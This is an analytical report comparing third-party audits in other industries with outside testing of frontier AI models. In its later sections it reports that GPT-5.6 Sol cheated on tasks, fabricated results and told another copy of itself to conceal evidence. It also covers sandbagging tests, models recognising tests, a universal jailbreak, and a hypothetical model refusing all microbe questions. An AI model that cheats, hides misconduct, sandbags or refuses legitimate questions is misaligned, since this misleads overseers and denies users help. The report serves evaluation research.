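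The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. Plants less than 1.5 times over the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent for plants more than ten times over. In terms of the four steps, better auditing made the findings accurate and known to the regulator, but plants improved only where they expected a serious reaction.

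The size of the effect is uncertain. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules contribute to it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effects might weaken after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

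### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, and when it did, the pollution auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. But the researchers introduced it for every auditor in the scheme at once, so something else that changed at the start of 2010 could also explain the rise.

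The evidence about back-checks is weaker. Late in the experiment, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules just after one of their readings had been back-checked, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Comparing each firm with itself also rules out the simpler explanations that better auditors joined the scheme or that extra income made auditors more careful in general.

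Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the measurements, or accept a bribe from the plant. If plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business even with back-checks. The experiment therefore gives much less support to a reform that copies only the central payment pool than to one that copies all the changes.

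### Restaurant hygiene grades

The Gujarat reform gave a regulator better information, but a race to the top also needs the public, or at least customers, to compare companies. The best-known test of public comparison began in Los Angeles County in January 1998, two months after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Health inspectors began giving each restaurant a card showing a grade of A, B or C, or its numerical score if that was below 70 out of 100. Many cities in the county required restaurants to display the card in the window, and others let the owner choose.

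*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, reported three effects of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Where display was mandatory, inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or about 5 per cent. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue. With mandatory cards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at A-grade restaurants and 0.7 per cent at B-grade ones, and fell by 1 per cent at C-grade ones. Finally, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent.

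The hospital figures mattered most, because scores can rise without any change in hygiene. In July 1997, before the cards existed, the county removed the subjective part of its inspections, which alone raised scores by about eight points. Inspectors may also become reluctant to give a low grade once it can hurt a business. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Daniel Ho of Stanford found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

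*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the hospital result, extending the data from five years to 26 and adding records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer records revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which peaked in the south of the state around 1994 and was already receding when the grade cards were introduced. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch, and egg producers responded with stricter safety measures.

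Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which had escaped the salmonella outbreak. They therefore credited the restaurant grade cards with a decline in illness that other southern counties shared. In neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades, the salmonella rate fell by 41 per cent in 1998, twice the fall in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to southern counties that had not changed their grading policies and found the same apparent effect there.

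They also found that the statistical model relied on the false assumption that food-borne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In fact, one was falling and the other rising. With this corrected and the rest of southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of mandatory cards dropped to zero. When the corrected model used the whole of California as the comparison, an estimated fall of about 18 per cent remained. This shrank to about 10 per cent, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers counted campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

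In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their conclusion. They accept that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the decline elsewhere in southern California, but suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues looked for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. Spillovers also would not easily explain why illness began to fall years before the cards existed, or why it fell faster in Orange County than in Los Angeles.

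The cards may still have affected health. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledge that methods that avoid false positives cannot reliably detect even a substantial effect in these data. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, so one outbreak can change the total considerably. Ho and his colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still evidence that customers react to simple, visible grades. The evidence that restaurants became safer as a result is weak.

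*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants, also found that the presentation of scores matters. When the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12 per cent at low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. This is some evidence that public grades can change what restaurants do, though the change was measured only by the inspections themselves.

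The Los Angeles study had a large influence on policy before anyone challenged its health finding. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after its publication. In 61 per cent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness.

### Hospital report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can recognise risks that official records miss. Hospitals and surgeons could therefore improve their published results without getting better at their work, by avoiding the patients most likely to die.

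Suppose a hospital operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 2 per cent die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10 per cent die. Its overall death rate is 3.6 per cent. If it turns away ten of the sicker patients, the rate falls to 2.9 per cent, even though its surgeons are no more skilled. Adjusting for risk would remove this advantage entirely only if the adjustment were perfect.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national records of elderly patients to study the effects of report cards in the two states. Hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the cards did not cover. One benefit was that a larger share of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, according to *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a summary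 by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Overall, however, Dranove and colleagues found higher spending and worse health, especially among sicker patients, and concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

All four steps appeared to work in this case. The states measured deaths and published the results, the results mattered to hospitals, and hospitals changed what they did. But the change that improved a hospital's figures was not the one the public wanted. An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to refuse every question about dangerous microbes. The model would do well on a test of whether it helps people make pathogens, but would be useless to a doctor treating an infection. An assessor can catch this only by also testing whether the model answers legitimate questions.

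### Random workplace inspections

A study of workplace safety in California avoided the main weakness of the restaurant research, because the state's safety agency picked some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Inspection reduced injury rates by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. It found no sign that inspected employers cut jobs, lost sales or were more likely to close.

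These are good results on an outcome people care about directly, and injuries are common enough to count. But the inspectors were government officials whom employers did not choose or pay, and the agency could fine employers that broke the rules. The study is therefore evidence for inspection backed by enforcement. It is much weaker evidence about private assessors who visit by invitation and cannot penalise anyone.

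### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Case histories can show what goes wrong inside a respected assessor, which experiments and statistical studies rarely do. However, nobody can know what would have happened under different arrangements.

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001. Enron had been hiding debts and inflating its profits while Andersen approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services.

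Some people at Andersen saw the problem. Carl Bass, a member of the internal group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to parts of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from Enron matters in early 2001. So the first of the four steps at least partly worked, since an assessor found a problem, but the second failed because investors saw only Andersen's approval.

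An assessor's reputation protects the public only if it matters a great deal to the people who write the report. Andersen had good reason to protect its reputation, since Enron supplied less than 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue. But the partners who handled Enron's account depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. The scandal destroyed the firm within a year, as clients left and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned that conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

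Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body with power to investigate and fine them. Three former heads of the American securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors at fixed intervals, but Congress did not require it. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

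### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that commercial interest contributed to inaccurate credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one credit rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

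Honest mistakes also contributed. The agencies' models underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, so a second agency's rating added little protection.

The ratings failed at the first step, because the agencies did not identify the risk or did not report it. But the third step worked. Investors bought securities because of their ratings, and regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated ones. The mistaken ratings did more damage because so many people acted on them. In 2008, after most of the damage had occurred, New York's attorney general secured an agreement that rating agencies would be paid in advance, one of the remedies that economic theory recommends.

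### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out part of its certification work, so the agency doesn't need to match the industry's staff and expertise. As a result, Boeing employees judged whether parts of Boeing's own aircraft met the rules. In the terms used for AI, much of the assessment was first-party work done under a government's authority.

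The 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis described an earlier version, which could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees, whereas the version in service could move it by 2.5 degrees.

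Before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, important information did not reach the officials who needed it. In December 2018, after the crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

American commercial flying became extremely safe during decades in which the FAA delegated much of its work, so the case does not show that delegation always fails. But delegation requires a regulator that can tell when the delegated work is wrong and is willing to act quickly when it learns of a danger.

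### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is a more encouraging example. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who wanted to know which of the new electrical products were likely to cause fires. UL tested products against written safety standards and let manufacturers put its label on those that passed. It also sent inspectors to factories to check that later units matched the one it had tested.

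At first, no general law required manufacturers to take part. Insurers preferred buildings with approved equipment, and over time retailers and local electrical inspectors came to expect the label. All four steps held: UL found hazards, its label showed which products had passed, insurers and retailers cared about the label, and manufacturers changed products that failed.

Payment by the assessed company does not always corrupt assessment. Manufacturers paid UL for its tests, as plants in Gujarat paid their auditors, but UL's position differed in several ways. Insurers had founded it and had their own money at risk, and if it had approved dangerous products, they would have started to see the results in their claims. UL also had many clients and did not depend on any one of them, while those clients had few other laboratories to turn to.

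The history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) shows that voluntary certification can last and become widely accepted when a party that pays for accidents supports it. The history is weaker evidence of how much UL improved safety, because electrical codes and municipal inspection spread during the same period, and no otherwise similar city or country went without UL.

### What carries over to frontier AI

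The finding most likely to apply to AI is that an assessor's incentives can matter more than its qualifications. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they had the right degrees, faced limits on how long they could serve a client, and risked losing their certification. Andersen and the rating agencies were far richer and more prominent, and they also failed while their clients paid them. The size of the Gujarat effect is much less likely to carry over. Many AI assessors are nonprofits whose staff care about safety for its own sake, so they may be much more honest to begin with than Gujarat's auditors were, with less room to improve.

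AI is unlikely to have its own version of the Gujarat experiment, because there are too few frontier developers for researchers to divide into two groups and expect chance to even out the differences, as it did among 473 plants. Random assignment could still stop developers from choosing a lenient assessor. It would need adjusting, because an assessor may take months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly. They also note that a concentrated market gives assessors more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

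Frontier models also change faster than factories. A back-check ten days after an audit is informative if the plant still has the same boiler and chimney, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. However, a developer, unlike a factory owner, can keep an exact copy of the version that an assessor tested, and a second assessor can later repeat the test on that copy. This would reveal careless or dishonest testing, but not whether the public was using a different version.

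A harder problem is that AI assessors have no agreed measure of harm. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and compared them with a legal limit. If two AI assessors disagree about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, the disagreement may come from leniency, different methods or a real scientific dispute. Paying them for accuracy would require first settling who was right. Planted faults would avoid this problem, because whoever planted them knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues point to theoretical work by Rahman (2012) on a similar contract, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices. Planting faults would test whether assessors can find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, but not whether they can find unfamiliar ones.

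Finally, the worst outcomes from AI would be very rare, and perhaps without precedent. Researchers could not settle whether restaurant grades reduced illness even with hundreds of hospital admissions a year to count. Nobody will be able to measure whether assessment has reduced the rate of AI catastrophes, so researchers will have to rely on indirect signs such as test scores and published policies. As happened in hospitals, such signs can easily improve while outcomes get worse. Insurers would also lack data. UL's backers could compare its judgements with a steady record of fires, but an insurer of catastrophic AI risk would have to base its premiums partly on assessors' findings, with almost no claims to show whether those findings were right.

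## Tests of models by invited assessors

A developer that invites an assessor to test a model before release chooses which version to supply and how long the assessor may use it, and often has a say in what the assessor publishes. METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is one of the best-documented examples, partly because the test went wrong.

### One engagement from start to finish

METR first signed a non-disclosure agreement, as OpenAI's assessors normally do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes examples of the terms such agreements can contain. Under these terms, the assessor may use its work for non-commercial research but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version not released to the public, and anything the assessor discovered by using it. Assessors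 often learn most from versions without safeguards, which OpenAI does not release, so OpenAI keeps more control over findings that depend on deeper access.

OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. METR lives mainly on philanthropy. It accepts free computing credits from the major developers but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

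OpenAI gave METR API access to two versions of Sol, which METR (2026) describes as the final version and a "railfree" one. The term "railfree" suggests a model with fewer restrictions. METR could also read Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a guide to running Sol in Codex, its software for coding agents, and answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company. In a comparable test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September, METR had ten business days of API access and used five tasks (METR, 2026).

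METR wanted to know Sol's "time horizon", a measure of how long a task the model can complete. People with the relevant skills first do each task while METR times them. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. It is more reliable only on shorter tasks. If b is 1, for example, a model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person 3 hours or less.

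Sol cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. METR detected this more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
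| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper limit in the second row exceeds five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

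METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR thus endorsed a safety claim largely on evidence it had not produced, which it openly acknowledged.

METR then sent its draft to OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve it. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the test as formal oversight that the public can rely on. Anthropic could likewise review and edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5 before printing it in the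 system card.

A capability test like this one measures what a model can do, so it may not find a fault for the developer to fix. In a test of safeguards, the developer may then close a gap and the assessor may try again. R&D World noted that OpenAI's own system card also reported that Sol cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. OpenAI restricted the initial release to a small group of partners, but its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes this to a request from the US government, not to METR's findings.

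### How much access assessors need

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside assessors but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it. The paper divides access into three parts (the model, information about it, and time) and combines them into three access levels (ALs). These levels describe only what an assessor receives and are separate from the AI Assurance Levels for audits.

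| Level | Access to the model | Information supplied | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers through an API, with filters on or off; versions without safety training; chain of thought | Broad description of training data; the model's standing instructions; statements about the developer's own tests; performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
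| AL2 | All of AL1, plus further training on the assessor's data, the probability of each output, and the filters' responses | All of AL1, plus tool settings and the methods behind the developer's tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus a full view of the model's internal workings and direct access to its filters | All of AL2, plus detailed contents of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" processes |

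Each added form of access helps with a different problem. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an assessor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. With access to output probabilities, the assessor can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning, which is further training, can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, and examining the model's internal workings may expose behaviour that almost no question would trigger.

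Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a dishonest assessor could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An assessor who works with several developers may unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another. Charnock and colleagues argue that existing precautions can address most of these risks. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, provide access that expires automatically, and appoint one staff member to handle assessors' requests. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers.

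That judgement is plausible for access to the model itself, since developers have at various times offered fine-tuning, output probabilities and control over how a model selects its words. It is harder to assess for information about training data, where no developer appears to have gone beyond the AL1 standard. The match between the levels and the EU code is also the paper's own interpretation, based on public accounts of what assessors received.

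### What assessors receive

Assessors often get less access than AL1 provides, especially less time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, half of the 20 that the EU code considers appropriate for most tests. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given assessors more than 20 business days.

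An assessor with one week can discover that a model needs further testing but may not have time to do it. In an early account of its methods, the AI Security Institute described a plan for three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier would trigger the next. Automated tests take a few days to run, or up to two weeks including checks and reporting. Adding manual work to draw out the model's abilities takes one to two weeks. Full expert red teaming or a human uplift study can take several weeks.

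Extra information or deeper access can't always make up for having too little time. Output probabilities let an assessor get a precise result from fewer attempts, but an assessor with five days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal test reports. Information also doesn't replace access to the model. Even an assessor who knows exactly what went into the training data may fail to find a hidden behaviour by asking the model questions.

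Developers have given assessors more access than usual to some models. OpenAI says that assessors of biological and cyber risks tested GPT-5 with and without its safeguards, and that several groups could read its chain of thought. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters worked and where they had failed. That work produced some of the best evidence that outside testing changes what developers do.

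### Weaknesses that developers fixed

The best case confirmed by both developer and assessor concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI and the US government's CAISI both described the episode in September 2025. CAISI had found two security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. CAISI had looked at the system before launch but found these flaws in the released product, so they reached the public before they were fixed.

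Other accounts of fixes rely mainly on the developers' own statements. Anthropic said in 2025 that the two governments' testers had examined successive versions of the filters protecting its Claude models, and that one of their findings led it to restructure those safeguards. OpenAI said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some led to engineering fixes and others to new training for its filters. Repeated testing of unreleased versions gave the developers a chance to make changes before launch, but neither company published enough for readers to match each weakness to its fix and retest result.

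Outside assessors have also changed how a developer tests its models. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a criminal could do with it. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods instead. It changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The assessors' influence is therefore easier to trace than in most system cards, although their advice improved the evidence about the model and may not have improved the model itself.

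An assessor and a developer may agree that a model has a weakness without showing that it was fixed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that experts at the AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5. This single pattern of attack, which gets past safeguards on many different requests, worked across the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. The institute also published the finding, but OpenAI's guidance does not mention a fix. Similarly, METR and OpenAI agree that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and neither claims that OpenAI stopped the cheating before release.

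These cases provide good evidence for the first of the four steps, since outsiders found real faults that the developers' own staff had missed. They also show that developers will repair faults when they learn of them. The evidence that outside testing makes developers more careful in general is much weaker. Developers choose which successes to describe, and an institute that depends on their cooperation has reasons to show that the arrangement works. None of these accounts describes a developer postponing a release because of an assessor's findings.

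### How effort changes the result

The result of a model test depends partly on the people and software running it. Testers call the work of drawing out what a model can do "elicitation". It includes writing better instructions, giving the model tools, and building a "harness", the software that lets it act over many steps and keep track of its progress. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in its early account that its methods were still far from revealing the most a determined attacker might achieve.

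Letting a model use more tokens (the short pieces of text it reads and writes) on each attempt can have a large effect. In one of the institute's tests, models tried to break into a simulated computer network. When the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. Such a result is therefore only a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

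OpenAI recommends that assessors also report the expected cost per successful attack when attackers could try many times. If each attempt costs $50 and one in twenty succeeds, a success costs $1,000 on average. That would be cheap for a criminal who expects to steal much more, even though a 5 per cent success rate may look reassuring.

Elicitation also affects tests of safeguards. The experts who broke through GPT-5.5's protections built their own harness, which reused the attack throughout a conversation. A tester who had tried only isolated questions might have reported that the safeguards held. But a test that allows unlimited time and money will overstate the danger from ordinary criminals. Results are useful when the effort in the test matches that of a described attacker with a stated budget.

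Cheating makes a model look more capable, whereas poor elicitation mostly makes it look less capable. METR first estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successful attempts and removed those that relied on shortcuts. An assessor without the full record of what the model did could not have made that correction.

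### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Developers and assessors worry in particular about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, for example to avoid restrictions that a high score would bring.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by creating situations in which the model understood that a high score might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6 to 100 per cent. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 per cent of these samples, compared with none in similar samples without the incentive to do badly. The model may therefore have answered honestly only because it recognised a test, and the scores alone can't rule this out. Apollo raised a similar concern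 about Claude Sonnet 4.5's unusually low rates of deception.

Sol cheated openly and sometimes tried to hide misconduct, including by telling another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI's monitoring caught these incidents, and OpenAI told METR about them. This partly reassured METR, because a company that detects such behaviour might also detect something worse. METR added that a future model with a cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

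The first part of this argument is weaker than the second, because catching a clumsy cheat is only modest evidence that a company would catch a careful one. The second part has serious consequences for pre-release testing, because it means a model may be dangerous whether it behaves well or badly. METR argues that settling the question requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which it has since begun to get in reviews of developers' internal data.

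### Scores and real work

METR's time horizon also shows how easily readers can overinterpret a test result. As METR (2026) explains in a note by one of its researchers, a horizon of 12 hours means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for that long, and the model usually finishes such tasks much sooner.

METR's tasks differ from most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), points out that software scores them, that they involve no other people or agents, and that few of them punish mistakes. He also objects that METR's human times come from a small and unrepresentative sample of its peers. METR acknowledges most of the differences between its tasks and ordinary work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole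 piece of work than when software checks the answer.

*Research acceleration* (2026), which uses OpenAI's data on its own research staff, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Treating these as three-hour and six-hour tasks in METR's formula gives a rough time horizon of a little over two hours. METR's lowest estimate for Sol, which came out months earlier, is about five times as long.

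The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses data of this kind to argue that test-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. The gap between forecasts and practice is real, but its size is uncertain because OpenAI's figures are estimates of its own performance, the tasks are those its staff happened to need, and success varied from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for one kind of programming. A low average can also hide a dangerous skill. An assessor of cyber risk needs to know whether a model can complete an attack, and can learn little about that from its average success across a developer's daily work.

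METR addressed part of the problem in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

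These results make it harder to infer from coding scores alone that a model could take over AI research. They also show a drawback of more realistic tests, which is that somebody has to read the work and judge its quality. Two careful judges may disagree, and a developer that dislikes the verdict can more easily dispute it.

### When a test runs out of range

A test can measure a model precisely only if it includes tasks the model usually fails. METR's set had grown to 228 tasks by January 2026, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Very capable models solve most of these, so the estimate of their ability depends on a few failures.

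Under METR's formula, one lucky success on the longest tasks could double a model's estimated horizon. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are ten tasks of 16 hours each, and b is 1. A model with a horizon of 40 hours would solve about seven of the ten, and a model with a horizon of 80 hours would solve about eight.

The published margins of error grew accordingly. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. A few months later, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein called that measurement "extremely noisy", but journalists and investors still tended to repeat the central figure of about 12 hours.

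Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because an unusually easy set of tasks would help all of them. A fixed test can show that one model is better than another even when it cannot give a sensible estimate of either model's ability. This gives limited help to a developer whose safety framework sets a threshold, because the developer needs to know how far the model is from it. Longer tasks would extend the test's range, but people must first complete them to establish how long they take. Timing a task of several weeks is expensive even once, and models may improve before the results are ready.

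### FrontierMath and independence

A hard test can still be a poor one if the developer has an advantage that outsiders do not know about. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred mathematics problems, of which leading models could then solve fewer than 2 per cent. One of the test's main attractions was that the problems were unpublished, so a model could not have seen the answers during training. In December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25 per cent.

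Readers then learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch added an acknowledgement to its paper around the time of the o3 announcement, and in January 2025 its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, gave a fuller account. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back. A contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the relationship until around o3's launch, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

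Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used more computing power to test an earlier version of the model, on a different set of problems, so this score does not establish cheating either.

The dispute is therefore about what Epoch could prove, not a proven fraud. OpenAI's money might have been harmless if the public had known about it and OpenAI had not held the answers. Access to the answers might have been tolerable if an outsider had run the test on problems OpenAI had never seen. With undisclosed funding, access to the answers and no such outside test, readers had to trust an unwritten promise by the company that stood to gain most from a high score, whereas the Gujarat reform did not depend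 on anyone's promise.

METR's arrangements avoid some of these problems. It takes no payment from developers, keeps many of its own tasks, and now publishes notes on independence with its reports. But it still relies on developers for early access and benefits from developers' computing credits, and an assessor that annoys a developer could lose both.

### Standards for better tests

OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 is the most detailed response by a developer to the problems of validity. OpenAI asks assessors to state which of three claims they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with other models, or how well its safeguards hold. Each claim requires a different setup. Assessors testing a model's best performance should use the strongest harness a capable user might build. Those comparing models should fix the tasks, scoring and budget in advance, as METR does, even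 if this makes some models look weaker than they are.

Under the guidance, assessors would also check for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and sandbagging, and report how each affected the score. OpenAI says it gives assessors advice on elicitation and, where they need it, access to reasoning traces. These proposals are useful, and several of the examples above are available only because assessors already report such details. But the proposals would also give OpenAI some influence over the methods outsiders use to test its products. Assessors should be free to depart from OpenAI's advice on setup and to report what happened when they did.

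Assessors have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR (2026) helped to launch, published AEF-1 in 2025 to set minimum conditions for outside tests. It requires that assessors have "sufficient technical access" to assess the property being tested. It also recommends that they receive the developer's own results and details of known vulnerabilities where relevant, and that they be able to fine-tune any model that customers can fine-tune. More specific access levels could leave less room for argument over what counts as "sufficient".

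OpenAI's guidance sets no minimum time for an engagement and gives assessors no right to publish without approval. METR's report on Sol shows why both kinds of rule matter. METR identified the versions it tested, explained how it treated cheating and gave the results under each method, much as OpenAI had recommended a month earlier. Readers could see why the measurement had failed, but only because OpenAI had approved the report.

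## Testing by researchers without special access

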